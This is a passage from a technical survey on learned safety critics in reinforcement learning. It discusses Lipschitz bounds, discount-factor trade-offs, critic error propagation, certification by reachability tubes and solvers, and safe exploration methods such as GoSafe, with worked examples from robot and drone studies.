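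The dynamics can even be discontinuous. In an example from *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020), states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1. An action greater than the state leads to 1, a smaller action leads to 0, and an equal one leaves the state unchanged. A tiny change in the state can therefore send the system to the opposite end. But if the target is 1, action 1 reaches it from every state, so the value is the same everywhere.

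Noise can also smooth a value. In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) replace L_f with K_P, which limits how fast the probability distribution of the next state changes in Wasserstein distance. They prove that if γK_P < 1, the distribution of returns is Lipschitz in the state, even where individual trajectories separate exponentially. They argue that sensor noise and random exploration make this common in practice. In a fully observed deterministic system, K_P equals the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, so the theorem gives no extra help.

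Adding noise to the next state does not lower K_P either, because the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their means. Averaging over the noise does smooth the value function. Suppose values span a range of 100 and the noise on a one-dimensional state is normal with standard deviation 0.01. The average value after the noise then changes by at most about 4,000 per unit. This Lipschitz constant is finite, but it is so large that a margin of 1 certifies a radius of only 0.00025.

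A steep true value function weakens the Lipschitz argument even if the critic learns it accurately. More data would help the critic fit the function, but would not make the function less steep.

### What a smaller discount factor costs

Choosing a small enough γ always restores γL_f < 1. In the reach-avoid value of Li and colleagues, however, γ^t multiplies both the target margin and the safety margin t steps ahead. A small γ therefore shrinks the future margins the critic has to learn, especially those many steps ahead.

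If L_f = 1.2, γ must be below 0.833, so a target margin 30 steps away shrinks to at most about 0.4% of its size. If the margins lie between −1 and 1, a state that only just reaches the target in 30 steps has a value of at most 0.0042, and a state that will break the constraint after 30 steps has a value of at least −0.0042. A critic error of 0.01, only half a per cent of the full range, can give either state the wrong sign.

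The table shows how much of a distant margin remains when γ is at its limit of 1/L_f:

| L_f | Limit on γ | 10 steps away | 30 steps away | 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.990 | 91% | 74% | 37% |
| 1.05 | 0.952 | 61% | 23% | 0.8% |
| 1.2 | 0.833 | 16% | 0.4% | 0.000001% |

Shorter time steps don't help. If each step is a tenth as long, L_f falls from 1.2 to about 1.018, but the target is 300 steps away, so the margin shrinks by the same factor overall as before.

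The loss reflects a real limit on prediction. When gaps can grow by 20% per step, an initial difference of 0.0042 can grow to 1 in 30 steps, so a forward tube would also certify only a tiny region around the starting state. But a tube calculation can represent 0.0042 exactly, whereas a neural network has to learn it from examples.

Raising γ to 0.99 keeps 74% of a margin 30 steps away. But if trajectories separate at the full rate of 20% per step, the Hölder exponent is about 0.06, and the value is very steep. This trade-off between smoothness and signal is mathematical, but whether the remaining signal is large enough depends on how accurately the optimisation can fit the critic.

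### A smooth critic can be wrong everywhere

The critic's own slope is fairly easy to bound, since its weights are known. But this bound only limits how fast the prediction changes between states, so the prediction can still be far from the true value.

Suppose two states one metre apart have true long-run values of −1 and −0.5, so both lead to a violation whatever the robot does. Suppose also that the critic gives them values of 1 and 1.5. Its slope of 0.5 per metre is correct, but both signs are wrong. An engineer who trusted the critic would certify everything within 1.5/0.5 = 3 m of the second state. A critic that outputs 1 for every state would be even smoother, with a Lipschitz constant of zero.

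The original m/L certificate avoided this problem because it started from a measurement. To do the same here, the engineer needs a reference state where the critic's error is at most some known e. At a distance d from that state,

error ≤ e + (L_critic + L_V) · d,

where L_critic is the critic's Lipschitz constant and L_V is that of the true value. With e = 0.2 and both constants equal to 0.5, the error one metre away can be up to 1.2. Smoothing the critic reduces L_critic but leaves L_V and e unchanged.

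For learned dynamics, every recorded transition gives the model's exact one-step error at one state and action. The critic's error can't be measured this way, because the true long-run value depends on everything that happens afterwards under the best policy. A long test run shows how one policy performs from one start, but if it fails, another policy might have succeeded. A critic can therefore be smooth but wrong, mainly because the recorded data contain no true long-run values to compare it with.

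### Actions missing from the replay data

The critic evaluates actions as well as states, and Nakamura and colleagues explain how an ordinary training procedure can train it on the wrong actions. Their robot learns a world model, a network that predicts how the camera images will change. A safety actor then acts inside this model, and a replay buffer stores each transition as training data for the critic.

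A safety actor trained not to spill a bag of sweets may never grasp the bag. The buffer then contains almost no examples of lifting or dragging it, which are the actions a task policy will propose.

The robot arm has seven action variables. Trying just five settings of each would require 78,125 actions at every state, so untried actions are often far from any recorded one. At each step, Nakamura and colleagues' filter can evaluate about 7,600 candidate actions in 10 ms. It discards those that the critic rates as too unsafe, then returns the remaining one closest to the task policy's action. If the critic overrates a dangerous action enough to keep it from being discarded, the filter will return that action whenever it is the closest one left.

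Smoothing the safety margin with a gradient penalty was not enough to prevent spills. The version trained without the task policy's trajectories spilled sweets even though it had the same penalty as the successful version. The two critics differed in their training data. The comparison shows ten trajectories per method, so the 20% spill rate is imprecise.

### How one error reaches other states

Critics learn by *bootstrapping*, meaning the target for one state uses the critic's own estimate for the next state. Rudd-Jones and colleagues point out that irregularities in the critic therefore pass into its targets, which can then differ greatly between similar states. Overestimates spread in the same way.

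Suppose a robot drives through states A, B and C with a safety margin of 3 at each of them. Every action at C leads to a crash, so the correct value there is −1. However, the critic gives a value of 2 to an action at C that the robot has never tried, and the actor selects it. With the discounted safety update and γ = 0.95, the errors spread backwards:

| State | Correct value | Learned value | Error |
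|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| B | −0.80 | 2.05 | 2.85 |
| A | −0.61 | 2.10 | 2.71 |

The learned value of B, for example, is 0.05 · 3 + 0.95 · 2 = 2.05. The critic matches its targets at A and B exactly, so the training loss on the recorded transitions is zero. The error shrinks by only 5% per step, and at γ = 0.99 it would still be about 60% of its original size after 50 steps.

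The safety update keeps overestimates from growing without bound, because its target can never exceed the immediate margin g(s). But this limit is loose where a warning matters most, as with the braking car that still has a large margin but can no longer stop.

Training moves the actor towards actions with the highest predicted value, which makes the critic's overestimates more likely to matter. Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of −0.2, and the critic's errors are independent with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictions are correct on average, but the highest one will be about +0.05. A real network tends to make similar errors on neighbouring actions, which weakens this effect but also means that it can overrate a whole group of actions together.

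If the actor can try the overrated action, the result provides the missing data and the critic's value falls. This is harmless in an accurate simulator. On a physical robot, the correction may require a crash, and with a fixed data set it cannot happen because the actor collects no new data. The gaps in the buffer are a data problem, but the actor searches for overrated actions because it is optimised against an imperfect critic.

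### A critic that lags behind its actor

Even with suitable data, a critic can be poor if training does not fit it well enough. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, connect this to the fractal results. When the Hölder exponent is well below 1, a small change to the policy can greatly change its true value, and the critic needs many updates to fit the new value.

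PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, failed to find a good policy on the hopper task when each update used the whole batch of data. Splitting the batch into smaller parts gave the critic more updates per round, which reduced its error and improved the policy. Vanilla policy gradient, a simpler method, matched or beat PPO on the standard continuous-control tasks tested when only its number of critic updates was increased.

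This lag is an optimisation problem, and more training steps can reduce it. The critics in these experiments estimated reward, so the results do not show how many updates a safety critic needs. Extra updates also cannot reveal the outcomes of actions missing from the buffer.

### Safe behaviour may change faster between tasks

Many robots and software agents receive their task only when someone uses them. An engineer might hope that a system that behaves safely on one task will also do so on similar ones. This requires smoothness across tasks as well as states.

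Safety constraints can make the best path change sharply when the goal moves only a little. Suppose a drone has to fly to a point behind a pillar. If the point moves from slightly left of centre to slightly right, the direct path barely changes, but the shortest safe path may switch from one side of the pillar to the other.

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, study this question for disturbances instead of obstacles. Their theory concerns the linear system

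x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t,

where x is the state, u the control and w a disturbance. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu. The matrix Q defines the task by specifying which deviations matter most, while R penalises control effort and stays fixed.

Without a safety requirement, the best controller is u = K_unsafe(Q)·x, where K_unsafe(Q) is a matrix that depends on the task. The safe controller, K_safe(Q), instead maximises the reward under the worst disturbance of limited total size, a requirement that engineers call H∞ robustness. Write Lip(K) for the Lipschitz constant of the mapping from Q to the controller. The theorem states that

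Lip(K_safe) ≥ κ³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4·‖B‖²·‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(K_unsafe).

The alignment factor κ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when a single direction of the state combines nearly the slowest natural decay, the strongest control and the cheapest control effort. The theorem requires three assumptions:

- Without control, the state must decay quickly. The exact limit is ‖A‖ < 1/(1 + √2·(1 + ‖B‖²·‖R⁻¹‖)).
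- A, B and D must be symmetric and must commute with one another and with R. The system then splits into separate one-dimensional parts.
- At least one direction that attains κ must have nonzero entries in A and D, so that both the natural dynamics and the disturbance affect it.

The proof gives an upper bound on the ordinary controller's Lipschitz constant. For the safe controller, solving the one-dimensional problems exactly gives a lower bound from the slope of one solution.

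The coefficient in the theorem can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be less than one. If ‖B‖ = ‖R⁻¹‖ = κ = 1, the coefficient is 1/(6·‖A‖) and the first assumption requires ‖A‖ below about 0.26. At ‖A‖ = 0.25 the coefficient is 0.67, which is too small to show that safety makes the mapping steeper. At ‖A‖ = 0.1 it is 1.67, but the state then shrinks by at least 90% at every step without any control. The ratio grows as ‖A‖ shrinks partly because the ordinary controller depends less on the task.

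The experiments give broader support. In random linear systems with four state variables, the estimated Lipschitz constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, even when the assumptions failed. Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, then compared the agents' errors on familiar and new tasks:

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
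|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, finite data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 145 |
| | Safe, handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 25 |
| Customer-records agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The quadcopter's tasks were different target positions. The customer-records agent was a one-billion-parameter language model that imitated a much larger model as it carried out office tasks in a simulated web browser. For example, the safe teacher warned users about invalid email addresses.

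In each setting, the safe and unsafe teachers' errors were much closer on training tasks than on new ones. On new tasks, the safe teacher's error was about 1.5 times the unsafe teacher's for the language model and about 119 times for the linear system. These errors measure how far the agent's output was from the teacher's, so they do not directly count crashes or broken rules.

The result applies only indirectly to actor-critic learning, because all the agents learned by imitation. The theory also covers disturbances but not forbidden regions, and it uses the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for how hard it is to generalise. Still, the theory assumes perfect learning on the training tasks, so where its coefficient exceeds one, the steeper mapping is a mathematical property of the problem. The agents also perform poorly on new tasks because the training data covers only some of the possible tasks.

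### How much of this is specific to model-free learning?

Many practical systems are smooth in the region where they operate. In the pendulum experiment, the slope was almost exactly that expected of a Lipschitz function. Young and Pugeault trained two model-free actor-critic agents, SAC and TD3, on seven simulated tasks. On the three simplest, which involved moving a point mass or balancing a pole on a cart, nearby trajectories converged. The exponent depends on both the system and its policy, so feedback that makes trajectories converge can make the value smooth even if the uncontrolled system is unstable.

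However, average smoothness is weak evidence of smoothness at the boundary of the safe set. Two nearby states on opposite sides of the boundary can lead to very different futures, as at x = 0.5 in Li and colleagues' example. The value can therefore be steepest near the boundary, where its sign matters most.

Learning a model doesn't remove these difficulties. SAC, TD3 and the model-based agent Dreamer V3 all produced chaotic motion on the four more complex tasks, which involved a walker and a running cheetah. Dreamer's exponents were also positive on the three simple tasks, ranging from 0.015 to 0.033. On all seven tasks, they were above 0.010, the threshold below which the value function is guaranteed to be Lipschitz at γ = 0.99. This does not show that models make control less stable, because Dreamer trained for one million steps and the other agents for five million. When Young and Pugeault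 penalised the spread of Dreamer's predicted futures, the exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but was still positive on six of the seven.

Learned dynamics models also have gaps in their data, and a planner can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The factor L_f^t that makes a long-run value steep also widens a tube. However, an engineer can measure a dynamics model's one-step errors and bound how they grow, which recorded transitions do not allow for a critic. Ganai and colleagues write that it remains a challenge to verify that such learned approximations preserve the safety guarantees of reachability analysis.

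## Can a trained safety critic be certified?

To certify a critic, an engineer has to bound its error at every state where the robot will rely on it. The engineer can instead ignore the critic's values and certify the policy trained alongside it. Both approaches need more information about the dynamics than recorded transitions alone can supply.

### From a small residual to a small error

Suppose the engineer fixes the policy π. Let V̂ be the critic, V the exact discounted value of π, and B the update, so that BV̂ is the function that one exact update would turn V̂ into. The update leaves the exact value unchanged, so BV = V. If the Bellman residual is at most ε at every state and D is the critic's largest error, then at every state

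|V̂ − V| ≤ |V̂ − BV̂| + |BV̂ − BV| ≤ ε + γ·D.

The last step holds because the update is a contraction. The largest error must obey the same limit, so D ≤ ε + γ·D, which gives the classical bound mentioned earlier:

D ≤ ε / (1 − γ).

Fixing the policy makes the residual easier to compute, because the update uses only the action π(s) and doesn't have to find the best action. A positive exact value still certifies a state, because if this policy succeeds from there, some policy does. Only overestimates matter for safety. The update preserves order, so if V̂ exceeds BV̂ by at most ε everywhere, V̂ exceeds V by at most ε/(1 − γ), no matter how far V̂ falls below BV̂ at some states.

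The exact value must also have the right sign. It does with Li and colleagues' update but may not with Fisac and colleagues' update, so the engineer would need a further correction for the latter.

A recorded transition under π gives the residual at one state without any model, because the data already contain the next state. The residual between samples is harder to bound. Without disturbances, Li and colleagues' update for a fixed policy is

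BV̂(s) = min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), γ·V̂(f(s, π(s))) } }.

Let L_critic be the critic's Lipschitz constant, and let L_f here limit how fast the next state changes with the current one when π chooses the action. The residual's Lipschitz constant is then at most

L_critic + max{ L_g, L_ℓ, γ · L_f · L_critic }.

The engineer can bound L_critic from the network's weights and usually knows L_g and L_ℓ, but L_f depends on the robot and its surroundings. A check whose only data are recorded transitions therefore still needs a bound on the dynamics from another source.

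For example, let γ = 0.95, L_critic = 1.5, L_f = 1.05 and L_g = L_ℓ = 1. The residual's slope is then at most about 3. Suppose the largest sampled residual is 0.005 and every state is within 0.005 of a sample. The residual is at most

0.005 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.02

everywhere, and the critic's error is at most 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. The engineer can certify only states with a predicted value above 0.4. If the target and safety margins never exceed 1, an accurate critic gives such a value only to states that can reach the target within 17 steps.

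Three-quarters of this error bound comes from the gaps between samples. Halving the covering radius would reduce the bound to 0.25, but even the original radius requires 10,000 samples to cover a unit square and 10²⁴ to cover a twelve-dimensional unit cube.

The check at least rejects the smooth but wrong critics described earlier. A critic that outputs 1 at every state has a residual of at least 0.05 outside the target when γ = 0.95, because the update would lower its value there to 0.95 or less. The resulting error bound is at least 1, which is too large to certify anything.

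The samples also have to cover every state that the policy can lead to, because the derivation uses the critic's error at the next state. If the robot can leave the sampled region, the bound no longer holds even inside that region. If there are disturbances, the update needs the worst possible next state, but a recorded transition shows only the one that occurred.

### Certifying the policy instead

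Li and colleagues avoid these problems by not relying on the critic's values. Their training produces a control policy, a policy for the worst disturbance, and a critic. They then certify a small ball of starting states by simulating the control policy:

1. Run the policy from the centre of the ball for T steps without disturbances, and save the states x̄_t and the commands.
2. Calculate how far the true state could be from x̄_t if the robot repeats the saved commands. This is the tube recursion for learned dynamics, with the disturbance in place of model error.
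3. Look for a step t at which the whole tube is inside the target, with no part of the tube having violated the constraint up to then.

In that recursion, the initial gap is now the radius of the starting ball. The error added at each time step is at most L_d · ε_d, where ε_d is the largest possible disturbance and L_d bounds how strongly a disturbance affects the next state. If Δ_t is the tube's radius after t time steps, the third step requires ℓ(x̄_t) − L_ℓ·Δ_t to be positive at the chosen time t, and g(x̄_τ) − L_g·Δ_τ to be positive at every time τ up to and including t. If both conditions hold, the saved commands will take every state in the ball safely to the target for any disturbance of size at most ε_d.

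A bad critic cannot make this certificate false. At worst, it produces a policy whose simulated path fails the test. The state may still be safe in that case, because a better policy or a larger T might succeed.

The certificate can also miss states from which the learned policy would succeed, because it tests saved commands, which don't adjust to disturbances as the policy does. In Li and colleagues' one-variable example, a controller that observes the state can reach the target from any start between −2 and 0.5. With fixed commands, the disturbance widens the tube at every step. From x = 0, even full control takes 111 steps to bring the whole tube below −1, where the target begins. By then the tube is about 2 wide, too wide to fit between −2 and −1, the only part of the target that is safe. We calculate that no fixed commands can pass the test from starts above about −0.25.

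Part of the conservatism comes from the Lipschitz constants. Li and colleagues' second certificate reduces it with second-order cone programming, a type of convex optimisation. It encloses the possible states at each step in a convex set, then finds the lowest value of each target and constraint function over that set. For example, it computes the smallest distance between two drones over the set, instead of taking their distance on the simulated path and subtracting L_g·Δ_t. This takes longer, but both certificates were fast enough to run ten times a second in the two tasks tested. Their computing time grows polynomially with the number of state variables and the horizon, but covering a whole region with certified balls still takes a lot of computation in many dimensions.

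In the first task, a small drone had to overtake another on the way through a gate while staying out of the airflow around it. The two drones had 12 state variables between them, and the other drone's acceleration was uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². In the second task, which had 10 state variables, a simulated car had to overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. Li and colleagues estimated success rates from random starts and random disturbances. The table compares their policy with the most successful of the standard constrained-learning methods they tested on each task:

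| Starting states | Drone: Li and colleagues | Drone: best alternative | Highway: Li and colleagues | Highway: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reach-avoid set | 0.889 | 0.801 | 0.992 | 0.957 |
| Certified set | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.945 |

The critic predicted that the policy could succeed from every state in the learned set, but the drone failed from about one in nine of them. The critic was also supposed to allow for worst-case disturbances, which are harsher than random ones. The certified drone starts seem to be easier, since the best alternative also succeeded from 99.5% of them. That explanation doesn't fit the highway task, where the best alternative did slightly worse on the certified starts.

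Li and colleagues then flew real drones from 50 starts in the certified set. The drone overtook successfully from all 50, not counting a few crashes that they attribute to low batteries or to natural light disrupting the motion-tracking system. Excluding these crashes is reasonable for a test of the certificate, because the model included neither fault, but an estimate of how often the whole system would crash should include them.

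This certificate requires the dynamics f, their Lipschitz constants and a bound on the disturbance, even if the critic's training is model-free. An engineer who has only a learned model of the dynamics could treat its one-step error as part of the disturbance, if a bound on that error holds throughout the tube.

### Checking every state with a solver

When the dynamics are available as formulas, a computer can check a critic's residual at every state without sampling. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, do this for networks like DeepReach's, which learn a reachability value in continuous time over a fixed horizon T. The exact value satisfies a differential equation and equals a known function at time T. If the network's error at time T is at most ε₁ and its residual in the equation is at most ε₂ everywhere, its error at an earlier time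 t is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ · (T − t).

The proof treats the network as the solution of a slightly altered problem, in which the payoff drifts by up to ε₂ per second. Over the remaining T − t seconds, this drift can change the value by at most ε₂ · (T − t). Similarly, the discounted bound at γ = 0.95 multiplies the residual by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 20, an effective horizon of 20 steps. A fixed horizon avoids dividing by 1 − γ, but it gives no guarantee after time T, and the error bound still grows with T.

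Solanki and colleagues check the two error limits with dReal, a solver that searches for a state and time at which the network breaks either of them. dReal sometimes reports a false counterexample, but if it reports that none exists, the limits hold throughout the chosen region. The check therefore needs neither a covering set of samples nor a Lipschitz bound on the residual. When dReal reports a counterexample, the program collects extra training points nearby, retrains the network and repeats the check.

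The main demonstration is about as small as a control problem can be. The state is a position and a velocity, the control is the acceleration, and the horizon is 1. The network had one hidden layer of 16 units. Solanki and colleagues lowered the total error limit by 10% each time the network passed:

| Error limit | Extra training | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 837 s (initial training) | 1,367 s | Certified |
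| 0.270 | None | 22 s | Counterexample |
| 0.270 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Certified |
| 0.243 | None | 5,537 s | Certified |
| 0.219 | None | 237 s | Counterexample |

Further training could not bring the loss below the last limit, so the best certified error was 0.243. That is large for this problem, because the function that defines the starting set goes no lower than −0.5. Certifying this error took over an hour and a half, while finding a counterexample took at most four minutes. Certification takes longer because it has to rule out counterexamples across the whole region, whereas a search can stop at the first one. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits how large the network can be in practice.

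Putting a residual measured only on samples into the same formula would give a useful estimate of the critic's error, but not a certificate.

### Making the critic smoother

Robots that act on camera images usually have neither a formula for f nor a network small enough for a solver. Researchers have instead tried to make the critic smoother, which reduces one term in the residual's slope and can also make the critic more useful to a safety filter.

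Nakamura and colleagues apply the gradient penalty described earlier to pairs of safe and failed states in the world model's internal representation. They pick points on the straight line between the two states in each pair and penalise the margin network where its slope at those points differs from a chosen target. A second term in the loss pushes the margin to be positive for safe images and negative for failed ones. The penalty encourages a moderate slope at the sampled points but does not guarantee a limit on the slope anywhere.

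If the safety policy's action has value v at the current state, their filter accepts another action only if the critic gives it a value of at least

κ + α · (v − κ),

where κ is a small allowance for learning errors and α is between 0 and 1. On the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues used α of 0.85 and 0.925 in one set of tests. A margin that jumps at the boundary makes most actions look equally safe until just before a failure, so the filter gets little warning.

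The filter was tested on a simulated car that used camera images to steer around two obstacles. Without a filter, the car avoided a collision in 41% of 100 runs. With the filter, it avoided one in every run if the margin was smooth and in 97% if not. With the gradient penalty, the filter's average correction to the turn rate was 45% smaller than that of a filter that switches completely to the safety policy near danger. Without the penalty, it was only 13% smaller.

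These percentages exaggerate the effect of smoothing, because the switching filter with the smooth margin made larger corrections than the other switching filter, averaging 2.0 instead of 1.5. Compared directly, the two gradual filters made corrections averaging 1.1 with the penalty and 1.3 without it, a reduction of about 15%.

The real arm succeeded in 80% of trials overall, but results also differed widely between starting positions. From a start where the unfiltered policy always spilled the sweets, the smooth filter succeeded in all 20 trials. From another start, where the policy sometimes used a safe grasp, the filter succeeded in 40% of trials and the arm stalled in the rest. Nakamura and colleagues say that formal guarantees are unattainable because the representation, the dynamics and the critic are all learned.

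The filter evaluates candidate actions with the critic alone because the world model was too large to run on each one. Evaluating 30 actions through the model took 115 ms, and 50 exhausted the computer's memory. Using only the critic makes the filter fast enough for a robot arm, but it removes the step in which a model could check the critic's prediction.

### A stated limit on the critic's slope

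*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) limits the slope of the critic network. It monitors a robot arm whose policy imitates human demonstrations. At each step, a learned safety score combines how visible the object is, how familiar it looks and how well the gripper is placed to grasp it. The critic Q(s, a) predicts the worst discounted score for the rest of the task.

The policy is fixed, so Ahmed and Begum can run it to the end and calculate the training values backwards from success or failure, without bootstrapping. This requires many failures, so they built a visual simulation of the workspace from 100 photographs and ran about 500 perturbed trials per task, around 40% of which failed.

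Ahmed and Begum limit the critic's slope with *spectral normalisation*, which divides each layer's weight matrix by an estimate of its norm. They state a bound of 2.5 on the critic's Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope in 10,000 random tests was 2.31, which is consistent with the bound, but sampling cannot prove it. The stated method also doesn't explain the bound. Ahmed and Begum give a target norm of 1 for every layer, and their activation function never has a slope above 1. If every layer met the target, the product of the norms would limit the network's slope to 1, and a slope of 2.31 would be impossible.

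Even a valid bound would cover only changes in the critic's inputs. Those inputs include 128 numbers that a separate network computes from the camera image, and a small change in the image could change those numbers greatly. Even a small change in the inputs can matter. With a slope of 2.5, an input change of 0.02 can change the score by 0.05, enough to flip the classification of any state whose score is within 0.05 of zero. The bound therefore doesn't support Ahmed and Begum's claim that small rendering errors cannot suddenly flip the safety classification.

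When Q is negative, the monitor moves the proposed action in small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest. A Lipschitz bound does not help much if the critic is nearly flat, because the gradient then gives little indication of which way to go. Ahmed and Begum therefore added an *energy-shaping* term to the training loss, which makes Q peak at demonstrated actions and fall away around them. They compared three versions from 200 unsafe starting states:

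| Critic | Recoveries | Mean gradient | Average steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20% | 0.036 | 170 |
| Lipschitz constraint | 35% | 0.041 | 67 |
| Lipschitz constraint and energy shaping | 100% | 0.802 | 2 |

Most of the improvement came after adding energy shaping. A second comparison supports this. A classifier with the same Lipschitz architecture but no energy shaping detected unsafe states well, but 97.4% of its gradients in the unsafe region were close to zero, and it produced a successful correction only 6.9% of the time. That classifier also lacked the long-term training values, so energy shaping may not account for the whole difference.

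In full trials, the arm had to pick up a particular sweet or move an object into a bowl. Ahmed and Begum ran 200 simulated and 50 real trials per task, with and without the monitor. They report success rates of 20% to 25% without it and 100% with it. Some of the lower figures must be rounded or come from different trial counts, since 25.0% of 50 and 23.3% of 200 are not whole numbers. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the improvement, but 50 successes in 50 trials are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

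Ahmed and Begum call the states and actions with Q ≥ 0 an "empirical safe set" and do not claim that the set is invariant, because Q may be wrong or the workspace may differ from the one in the training data. On held-out data, the critic's false-safe rate was 0.84%, and the simulation had predicted success in 8% of real grasp failures. The claimed success applies only to objects within 5 cm and 30° of their demonstrated positions.

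The second reason is that there is no dynamics model. The recovery method borrows from Nagumo's theorem, which states that a system cannot leave a set if its motion at the boundary never points outwards. Applying the theorem requires knowing how an action moves the state. The gradient of Q shows only which change of action raises the predicted score, so the monitor can turn a negative prediction into a positive one without proving that the next state will be safe.

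The residual bound would not make it practical to certify this critic. With scores between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a useful error bound requires a residual below 0.01 everywhere. The critic's slope contributes 2.5 to the bound on the residual's slope. Even if we ignore the contribution from the dynamics, every state-action pair would have to lie within 0.004 of a sample, in a space with 149 state variables and 8 action variables.

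### A bound that applies only during training

A correct Lipschitz bound can also apply to something other than the action the robot takes. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy from a fixed data set with one critic for reward, Q_r, and one for hazard, Q_h. Q_h predicts the worst future violation, so positive values are unsafe.

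For a recorded action a that the hazard critic considers safe, training looks for an action â that minimises

‖a − â‖² − λ·Q_r(s, â).

The first term keeps â close to the data, and the second moves it towards higher reward. Where the derivative is zero, â − a equals λ/2 times the gradient of Q_r. If L_r and L_h are the Lipschitz constants of the two critics in the action, then

‖â − a‖ ≤ λ·L_r/2 and Q_h(s, â) ≤ Q_h(s, a) + λ·L_r·L_h/2.

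With λ = 0.02, L_r = 5 and L_h = 4, the training target is within 0.05 of the recorded action, and its predicted hazard is at most 0.2 higher. If the recorded action's predicted hazard is −0.2 or less, the critic therefore classifies the target as safe too.

The constants may be much less favourable in practice. Keswani and colleagues set the violation to −1 at every safe state and 25 at every unsafe one, so the correct hazards of two similar actions can differ by almost 26. If the trained critic's output changes by that much between actions 0.1 apart, L_h is about 260, and the bound in the example allows the hazard to rise by 13.

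Keswani and colleagues state that the bounds do not cover the actions the policy produces when it runs. At that point there is no recorded action. The policy draws random numbers, and a decoder network turns them into an action that need not be close to any training target. The bounds also limit only the critic's prediction, so they would not limit the true hazard even if the robot executed the training target.

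The method therefore adds a filter at run time. It generates several actions, discards those with a positive predicted hazard, and picks the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, it picks the action with the lowest predicted hazard. It also makes its random draws less varied as the predicted hazard rises. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that filtering reduces violations without eliminating them, because the critic may be wrong or all generated actions may be unsafe.

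The policy's average cost over three training runs, with 20 test episodes each, was within the limit on all 26 benchmark tasks. But the benchmark limits the average cost per episode and does not require every state to be safe. On one driving task with a limit of 10, the policy passed with an average cost of about 7.

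## Can a model-free learner stay safe while it trains?

A safety certificate obtained after training can't prevent a robot from breaking during training. To stay safe from the first trial, the learner needs some prior knowledge. In place of a full dynamics model, a designer can supply a controller that already works, a policy that changes the situation slowly, or the option of doing nothing. The learner can also estimate how each action affects the safety margin. The guarantees range from safety at every moment of training to a limit on average losses, and some methods have none.

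### A controller with only a few settings

Many robots use a controller with a few adjustable parameters. The learner can test parameter values θ by running the controller from a starting state s and recording the smallest safety margin during the run, G(θ, s). Because G(θ, s) accounts for the whole run, the learner never has to predict the next state.

SafeOpt, described earlier, searches for good settings in this way, but it cannot cross a band of unsafe settings to reach safe ones on the other side. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get around this by interrupting bad runs. Their algorithm keeps a safe set of pairs, each made up of settings and a starting state. If l is a lower bound on G(θ, s), another pair (θ′, s′) is safe when

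l − L_θ · ‖θ − θ′‖ − L_s · (‖s − s′‖ + μ) ≥ 0.

L_θ and L_s are the Lipschitz constants of G, and μ accounts for rounding the state to a grid. Suppose l = 0.6, L_θ = 10, L_s = 2 and μ = 0.01. Changing the settings by 0.02 subtracts 0.2 from l, changing the starting state by 0.1 subtracts another 0.2, and the rounding subtracts 0.02. That leaves 0.18, so the new pair is safe.

GoSafe explores in three stages:

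1. It starts from the usual state and uses SafeOpt to improve the settings.
2. It varies the starting state as well, to learn from which states the known settings keep the robot safe.
3. It tries settings from anywhere in the range and watches the state. If the state reaches the border of the safe set, the robot switches to settings known to be safe from there.

Without the second stage, the robot would know a backup for few states and would have to interrupt many experiments. An interrupted experiment does not prove that its settings were unsafe, so GoSafe may try them again once the safe set has grown.

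Baumann and colleagues prove that with GoSafe, the robot satisfies the constraint at every moment of every run, including during training, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires a safe seed set, correct Lipschitz constants, a correct bound on the Gaussian-process norm, and continuous monitoring of the state. GoSafe also finds settings close to the best ones if the best run never touches the border of the largest safe set GoSafe can learn. If that run did touch the border, the robot would interrupt it every time.

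L_s is the hardest of these constants to justify, because G is an undiscounted long-run value and can jump between neighbouring states even when the dynamics are smooth. A finite L_s is most plausible for settings that stabilise the robot, since their trajectories converge.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on a rotating arm, by tuning two feedback gains. The first stage took 20 runs and the second took 100. GoSafe interrupted most runs in the third stage but eventually found a separate safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. A standard optimisation method that learns constraints by violating them found similar controllers after 28 and 18 runs, but with 10 and 7 failures respectively. Baumann and colleagues set the confidence factor and the trigger for the backup by hand and measured the state 50 times a second, so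 the theorem does not strictly cover this test.

The method scales poorly because it has to search the space of settings. With ten values per gain, two gains give 100 combinations and ten gains give 10 billion, even before the algorithm varies the starting state. A small neural-network policy with two hidden layers of 32 units has over a thousand weights. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes methods of this kind as limited to simple policies such as PID controllers, which have three gains.

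### A cautious policy to stay close to

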